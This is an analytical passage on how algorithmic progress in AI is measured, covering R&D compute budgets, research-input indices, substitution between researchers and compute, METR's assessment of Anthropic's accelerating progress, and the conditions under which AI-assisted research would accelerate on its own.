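Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 at its highest setting scores 2.51, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

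The same pattern appears over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Anyone who measured progress by pretraining loss alone would have seen very little, even though the products became much more capable.

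In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how general this is among reasoning models with published parameters. He found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast among models with equal pretraining loss as among the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). About half of the progress therefore did not depend on lower loss. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading closed models, or if companies could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into other methods.

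Gains from reinforcement learning are hard to assign to either compute or better methods. It is a method, but it also uses compute, and its gains can grow as companies spend more on it. Reasoning models also use extra compute for every answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the shift to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but made them much more expensive to run. Because training compute excludes the compute used to run models, the whole gain is counted as efficiency, even though part of it comes from extra hardware use that customers pay for with every answer.

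### Less training compute than outsiders had assumed

Kaplan wrote in the same December article that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

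His statement is compatible with the estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year. At that rate, methods account for 56 per cent of the growth in effective compute even if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. They account for a larger share at a company whose training compute grows more slowly, reaching 72 per cent if that compute only doubles each year.

Kaplan's correction also affects the estimates. Outsiders who overstate the compute used to train recent models understate those models' efficiency, just as counting too much capital lowers measured TFP. If the overstatement has been growing, they have also underestimated how fast efficiency improves. Overstating compute by the same factor every year, such as two, would not change the estimated growth rate.

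Anthropic's progress still depends on its spending on hardware. The figure of 10^26 operations covers the training of released models, and the research that produces better methods also needs compute for experiments. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

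## What AI companies' research budgets buy: compute, researchers and data

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest included experiments to find out which methods work.

### OpenAI's compute in 2024

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the total for research compute $2 billion. It added this to the training figure because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training.

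The most expensive final run was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. If it used 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour, it would have cost about $370 million. At the top of all three ranges, it would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. The guess about accounting matters less. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, the final runs' share would be about 8 per cent.

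The remaining 90 per cent covered research runs, but also generating text for later training and training models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI therefore spent less than $4.5 billion on experimental compute, meaning the research runs themselves, though how much less is unknown.

### Other developers

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated cost of the models the companies had released. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) uses better data, from measurements of graphics processor (GPU) use during the development of OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

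| Developer | R&D compute | Share used in final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OLMo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

*Sources: Denain and Wu; Morrison and colleagues. The OLMo 3 total leaves out the generation of synthetic data.*

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. The higher share of spending that went to final runs at MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, which Denain and Wu thought could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the family of models it belongs to, the share falls to 12.2 per cent. The company figures measure spending, and because chips often sit idle between experiments,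 final runs probably made up a larger share of computing operations.

Experiments and failed runs took 68.5 per cent of OLMo 3's pretraining compute and more than 90 per cent of the compute at every later stage, including reinforcement learning. An earlier generation of models had a simpler process centred on pretraining, and development took only about half of all compute, or about one GPU-hour for every GPU-hour of final training, compared with 4.6 for OLMo 3. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, since each has its own settings and data to test.

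### What the researchers cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates staff costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs when pay included company shares, and about a fifth to a third when it did not. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of contributors OpenAI listed rose from 25 to 284 and hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million, while the staff share hardly changed.

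Cottier and colleagues had no payroll records, so for most of the models they assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project while it lasted. They estimated that a full-time researcher cost about $330,000 a year, with a plausible range of $210,000 to $690,000. They also assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. If it took about ten times as much, as at OpenAI in 2024, a staff share of a third of total costs would fall to roughly a tenth.

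Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models, according to a Voronoi graphic based on Epoch AI's data. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff, marketing and everything else, so staff accounted for at most about 40 per cent of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and R&D compute.

### How fast the inputs grow

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s. These counts include people in sales, law and operations, so the number of researchers grew at the same rate only if their share of staff stayed the same.

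For compute, they use an estimate that the total capacity of the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. But the leading developers Epoch AI studied probably use less than half of that capacity, so their own compute could have grown at a different rate. Epoch AI also reports that growth in the capacity added each quarter by chip sales slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Compute spending at individual companies has grown faster than 2.5-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, though this spending includes the cost of serving customers.

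Companies have recently begun to use research compute to run AI agents that write code and manage experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference (running trained models to help with programming) grew 100-fold in the six months to July. The share must have started at or below 1 per cent, but OpenAI did not publish its level, so it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. OpenAI also cautioned that such figures do not on their own measure research progress.

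### Building an index of research input

To compare research progress with research effort, economists need to combine these inputs into one number. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending:

growth of research input = sum of (spending share × growth of input)

Spending shares serve as weights for the same reason as in growth accounting. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If companies misjudge what their inputs are worth, the shares reflect their beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

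Because these inputs multiply several-fold each year, the growth rates have to be logarithms. Suppose a hypothetical company has the following budget:

| Input | Share of research spending | Growth in a year | Share × ln (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30% | 2.5× | 0.27 |
| Experimental compute | 65% | 3.3× | 0.78 |
| Inference for research | 5% | 10× | 0.12 |
| Index | 100% | 3.2× | 1.17 |

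Research input grows by a factor of e^1.17, or about 3.2. If the company's algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year, the return to research is ln 3 ÷ 1.17, or 0.94. On a steady path, one per cent more research input would eventually raise efficiency by 0.94 per cent. If compute grew only 2.5-fold, research input would grow 2.7-fold and the return would be 1.11. An error in measuring compute growth can therefore move the estimate from below one to above it.

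When an input grows a hundredfold, its weight also changes so much that the measured growth in research input depends on which date's weight is used. Suppose inference rises from 0.05 to 5 per cent of a research budget that is otherwise unchanged. This increases research input by 0.2 per cent using the starting weight, 26 per cent using the final weight, and 12 per cent using the average of the two. Young's critics in the East Asian debate encountered the same problem when choosing a valuation year, but over 25 years instead of six months.

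### Why there is no good price index

Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index is suited to correcting total AI research spending for inflation, since the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not. Consumer prices would be far off for both. Dividing spending by scientists' wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, works when wages are most of the budget, but it ignores how much more computing each dollar buys over time.

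A company that built its own price index from wages and chip prices would still have to decide whether to track the price of a fixed amount of arithmetic or the cost of an experiment. Cottier and colleagues assume that the price of a fixed amount of arithmetic falls about 28 per cent a year, but they find that the cost of a final training run among the largest models has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 because the runs have grown so much. Compute is therefore getting cheaper if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size, but each experiment is getting much more expensive if it has to keep pace with the largest models.

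Suppose a company triples its research budget, spends 70 per cent of it on compute and raises pay by 10 per cent. If compute is measured in operations, the company's input prices fall by 18 per cent and its research input grows 3.7-fold. If compute is measured in experiments the size of the largest training runs, input prices rise by 90 per cent and research input grows only 1.6-fold. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same period, research input would have grown faster than efficiency by the first measure and much more slowly by the second.

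The price of inference is even less settled. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

### Could more researchers make up for less compute?

The index describes only small changes from the company's current mix of inputs. Predicting what happens when one input stops growing requires the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another and also came up in the debate over East Asia. If the elasticity is above one, researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones. If it is below one, they produce ideas faster than the company can test them.

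A common formula for combining the two is

research effort = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The table shows research effort after L increases from one while K stays at one.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
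| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 (poor) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If researchers and compute substitute poorly for each other, adding research labour can at most double research effort unless the company also buys more compute. How well they substitute makes a modest difference for a company that hires ten times as many people, but an enormous one if AI systems can supply a thousand times as much research labour.

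Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook, pay from financial statements where these existed and from job advertisements and salary websites elsewhere, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They then estimated

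ln (research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln (wage ÷ price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used so much more of it per employee that the share of spending on wages fell. This implies that companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, and the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58. But a company training larger models may need larger experiments, whatever the price of compute. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the size of each company's training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Under this second approach, the price of a large experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had devoted a larger share of their spending to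 experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable, because the study had almost no data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was one-third of its training compute in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction would not matter if it had stayed constant, but the shift between generations of OLMo models suggests that it can change a lot. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, one of the second model's two inputs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

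They tried several variations and described the results as qualitatively similar. However, one change to how compute prices were calculated lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Values above one indicate easy substitution and values below one indicate poor substitution, but 0.89 is too close to one to settle the matter. Wages, staff, chips and model sizes also all changed steadily in the same direction for a decade, so anything else that changed steadily could account for part of the pattern.

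*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 review, still described the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed. Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments in which a company randomly varies how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with double the researchers, double the compute or double both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and compute are poor substitutes, and hiring could not make up for a halt in compute growth.

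### Data as an accumulated input

Companies also accumulate data. Like a machine, a collection of text or exercises costs money to create and then contributes to several models. But companies can copy data for almost nothing and use it in any number of training runs at once. A model does learn less each time it trains on the same data again.

The largest stock of training data is text that people wrote for other reasons, and developers are using it much faster than people add to it. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, after finding that developers could train effectively on filtered web pages and reuse the same text several times. They estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000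 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

Such forecasts follow from the rule that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, under which a hundred times the compute requires ten times the data. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, data has to double each year. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. After three more doublings, a dataset of that size would reach nearly 300 trillion tokens in 2028. If training compute has grown more slowly than outsiders thought, as Kaplan's figures for Anthropic suggest, the limit on data is further away.

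The first forecast was too pessimistic if it meant that pretraining would stall, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. It is too early to judge the revised forecast, since most of its range lies in the future and leading companies rarely say how much text they use. The revised forecast also covers only public text. Developers can still improve models after that text runs out if they can make or buy other training data.

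Companies can use compute to produce data by having models generate it, which is called synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues report that generating data for OLMo 3 took 4.9 million GPU-hours on an older type of chip. The estimated carbon emissions from this work were 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. Anyone counting only final training compute would miss this work and credit the resulting gain to better methods.

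A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of tasks with a way to check the answers, such as a software project with automatic tests. The model attempts the tasks, and its attempts become its training material. In developing the larger OLMo 3 reasoning model, generating these attempts used 87 per cent of the energy for the training specific to that variant. Tasks lose value as the model improves, because it learns little from those it nearly always solves. Morrison and colleagues removed such tasks before training. A library of environments therefore becomes obsolete somewhat as machines do, and this happens sooner when models improve faster.

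Companies also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write problems, model answers and marking schemes. Cunningham and colleagues found only minimal estimates of AI companies' spending on data, and suggested estimating the total from the sales of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale had $870 million. These sums cover many customers and exclude the data AI companies produce themselves, but they are not trivial compared with OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute.

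Leaving data out of the research index can bias it in either direction. If data took 15 per cent of the hypothetical company's budget and grew fivefold, with the other shares reduced in proportion, research input would grow 3.4-fold instead of 3.2-fold. If the company had built its data collection earlier and bought nothing new, the index would grow less than 3.2-fold, even though the old data still helped.

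Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether data will limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who think most improvements in method extract more from the same data, which would postpone any shortage. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who attributes most algorithmic progress to the data itself. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-off gain, but that companies may be able to keep expanding the supply of data for later training, partly by having AI systems design it.

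### Can companies accumulate skilled labour?

A company keeps the chips it buys until they become obsolete, but its researchers can leave and take much of their knowledge with them. One company can double its research staff in a year by recruiting from universities and rivals, but this leaves those rivals with fewer researchers. A workforce that grew 2.5-fold a year would be almost a hundred times larger after five years, and no field can train experienced scientists that quickly. Singapore faced a similar limit when it could no longer raise the share of its people in work.

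When the supply of experienced researchers grows slowly, part of a budget increase goes to raising their pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If a company doubles a researcher's pay to keep them, it spends more without gaining any research labour. Researchers do learn from experience, which is a form of accumulation, but counting employees doesn't measure it.

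Hiring more researchers might not speed up research in proportion. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that standard growth models leave out how hard it is to divide research among more people and then recombine their work.

AI agents could let companies acquire research labour by buying chips, and so accumulate it like capital. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about the base salary that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a human researcher, though the inference costs OpenAI less if its prices include a margin. The agents are not yet independent researchers,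 as people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the main constraint, and thinks compute may also become a tighter one.

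## Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 and the dispute over its cause

After October 2025, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as they had over the previous year and a half, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with Anthropic's research. Others suspect that much of it came from extra compute for experiments, or from a training method that OpenAI had adopted earlier.

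### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of this data, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

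Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Publishing everything might still not have ended the dispute, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

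The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, central estimate | 1.9× |
| AECI, 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
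| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

*Source: Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's assessment.*

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings as much improvement as 23 months did before. The figure falls to 1.4 when the estimate includes other developers, and METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4. The tests have well-specified answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on a growing number of them.

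An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at a factor of about 1.7, and Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised this to 1.9. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but the public data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to almost a tripling.

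### Training compute and the 80 per cent estimate

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A rough calculation shows how large the increase in compute would have had to be. It assumes that the capability index rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 12.3-fold a year. Doubling the pace of improvement would require growth of 12.3 × 12.3, or about 151-fold. If efficiency still only tripled, training compute would have to grow about 50-fold in a single year. METR had Anthropic's records and could hardly have missed such an increase, which would also be difficult to reconcile with Kaplan's later statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

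Ruling out training compute does not show that AI assistance was responsible. METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this substantially uncertain. The estimate applies only to the recent pace, since METR thinks that other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for the estimate are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. In the system card for its Mythos model, Anthropic had attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

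METR found that AI does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although some researchers saw signs that it soon might. For now it mostly makes people faster. Cotra calculated how much faster they would have to be to double overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute are equally important and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the acceleration in methods, or 4-fold to 9-fold.

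Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore raised her estimate to about tenfold, with a wide margin of error. This is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic staff informally reported.

Such reports are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, proposed a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under this definition, the company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Someone who writes code ten times as fast but spends most of the week on other work falls well short of a fourfold gain. Greenblatt considered a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

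### Research compute bought in response to AI

Cotra's calculation leaves experimental compute on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would not have left it there, because researchers who produce more ideas have more use for chips to test them. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

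Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. With the same research compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each additional chip also becomes worth 1.46 times as much, since its value depends on how many ideas there are to test. A company that had been buying chips until the last one was worth only its price will therefore buy more. Under the formula, it stops when research compute has also doubled, which makes progress 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the acceleration and research compute for 45 per cent.

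Applying this division to METR's 80 per cent gives the following split of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

| Source | Share of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance to researchers | 0.55 × 80% = 44% | 1.33× |
| Research compute bought in response | 0.45 × 80% = 36% | 1.26× |
| Everything else | 20% | 1.14× |
| All together | 100% | 1.9× |

AI's share is therefore below half, and would exceed half only if labour's exponent were above 0.625. The objection is compatible with METR's conclusion about training compute, because Anthropic could have bought far more chips for experiments without using more in the final training of its models.

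The extra compute also lowers the productivity gain needed to explain the acceleration. If better methods arrive 2.5 times as fast and research compute stays on its old path, then under Tadepalli's formula, labour must become 5.3 times as productive. If research compute rises in proportion, a 2.5-fold gain is enough. Anyone who ignored the additional experiments could therefore mistake a modest gain in researchers' productivity for a much larger one.

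Whether METR and Tadepalli disagree depends on what METR's 80 per cent includes. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had neither the direct gain nor its reason to buy the additional chips, so in that sense AI could be responsible for 80 per cent. With AI assistance but no additional chips, the acceleration would have been about 1.33 × 1.14, or 1.5. The same ambiguity arises in growth accounting when better technology leads firms to invest in new machines. But if METR already excluded research compute from its 80 per cent, multiplying by 0.55 would remove it twice.

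The distinction matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If induced compute counts as an input, however, AI's contribution in the table is a factor of only 1.33. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

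### Did research compute rise enough?

Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. He also assumes that chips cost the same however many Anthropic buys. The company may have to outbid others for scarce capacity or divert chips from serving paying customers. Suppose that each doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.4 times as expensive. A company whose researchers became twice as productive through AI would then buy only 24 per cent more compute, and AI would account for 80 per cent of the combined contribution of AI and the added compute. METR's figure could then be right even as an estimate of AI's direct effect.

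Spending data provide a partial check. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on R&D compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion. If that had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached an annual rate of about $20 billion by the third quarter of 2026, half of Anthropic's compute spending. Doubling research compute relative to this trend would have used all of that spending, leaving nothing for customers. If research took three-quarters, or $30 billion, it would be at 1.5 times the trend. That would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5^0.45, or 1.2, and explain 28 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

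By this calculation, research compute mattered, but less than Tadepalli suggests. The result is fragile because the fourfold growth rate is for all of Anthropic's compute, not just research compute. If research compute had previously grown only threefold a year, the same $30 billion would be more than twice its trend, and Tadepalli's assumption would fit well.

Anthropic might also have bought the chips even if AI had not helped its researchers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the company's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, which would pay for more compute. Chips bought with that revenue would belong under "everything else", and METR's 80 per cent would be too high if it credited them to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures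 and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Allocation data going back before October 2025 would test Tadepalli's assumption directly.

### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

The pace of AI progress had already nearly doubled once, before AI systems were much use in research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 8 points a year before an acceleration in 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a time. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which depend on reinforcement learning.

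Anthropic's models accelerated only once, in late 2025, and not in 2024. As far as sparse data can show, the acceleration was about the same size as OpenAI's, and it also appears in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. The field as a whole did not double its pace twice and so quadruple it. After METR's report, nostalgebraist therefore asked whether Anthropic was just benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

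If so, part of the acceleration could come from increased compute even though total training compute grew no faster than before. For example, a company might use 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, then 99 and 42 a year later. Its compute for reinforcement learning would have grown 42-fold, but its total compute by only 41 per cent. Such growth requires little extra compute at first but cannot last, because reinforcement learning soon takes up a large part of the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the length of tasks that models can complete, therefore predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take people, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

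METR could check for such a shift because it saw Anthropic's training compute for each stage separately, but outsiders cannot. The 2024 acceleration shows that a doubling in pace is not by itself evidence of AI assistance. The timing fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025.

Nostalgebraist's account does not explain why METR, after seeing the internal data, attributed most of the pace in 2026 to AI. But METR's account requires some coincidence. If other factors caused much of the original acceleration and AI causes most of it now, while the pace has stayed roughly constant, the other factors must have faded about as quickly as AI assistance grew. That could happen if the early gains from reinforcement learning ran out.

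If the late arrival of reinforcement learning caused the faster progress, pretraining loss should stay on its earlier trend, and the effect should weaken as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute. If AI assistance caused it, pretraining research should speed up too, and the effect should grow as the models improve.

### When progress could speed up without more inputs

Even if METR is right about AI's share, Anthropic's progress accelerated while its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress speeds up while human researchers, compute and other outside inputs stay constant.

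Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition from the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ/A, where A is efficiency and Ȧ is the amount by which research increases it in a year. This ratio rises with A only if a one per cent increase in A raises Ȧ by more than one per cent.

Greater efficiency affects the flow of new improvements in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, which is the only effect in Jones's model of research. Greater efficiency also produces a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model can help with research. With C for capability, and ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y to X, the condition is

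ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The second term is a product because the effect passes through two steps. Suppose a one per cent rise in efficiency directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.6 per cent and also raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and each one per cent of capability raises the flow by one per cent. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If each one per cent of capability raised the flow by only 0.6 per cent, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow down.

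Full automation of research therefore does not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of making discoveries could grow faster than the machines improve. This possibility casts doubt on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve that term for a case more extreme than acceleration, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time. Progress can accelerate for a while without reaching that point, since the elasticities may fall once people, experimental compute or data become scarce.

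### The 15 per cent threshold

Percentages mean little on the ECI scale, so Cunningham and colleagues consider the effect of one extra ECI point. They calculate that the condition is met if that point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent.

A threshold near that figure follows from two numbers. One is the effect of efficiency on the index. Suppose that the ECI rises 6.5 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of efficiency, which means efficiency growing 2.7-fold. The other is the return to research, the growth in efficiency that one per cent more research input eventually supports. With a return of one, keeping progress steady while efficiency grows 2.7-fold requires research input to grow 2.7-fold as well, because each new discovery takes more work. AI must supply all of this growth if nothing else increases, and it has 6.5 points of extra capability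 with which to do so:

required gain per point = 1 ÷ (6.5 × return to research) = 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, based on how much faster engineers are said to work with AI. At 15 points a year, this compounds to a 3.6-fold annual rise, while 15 per cent per point would compound to about 8-fold.

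A gain of 9 per cent would still make progress last longer after outside inputs stopped growing. It would offset 0.09 × 6.5, or about 59 per cent, of the growing difficulty of research. In a field that had been doubling its research effort every year, the rate of progress would take about three and a half years to halve, compared with about 17 months without help from AI.

The threshold is also uncertain. If effective compute grows 12-fold to 25-fold a year, an effect of 6.5 implies that the best models gain 16 to 21 points a year, somewhat more than the 15 that Epoch AI measured. Choosing an effect that matches the measured pace raises the threshold to between 17 and 21 per cent. A higher return to research lowers the threshold, and with a return of 1.7 the current 9 per cent would be enough.

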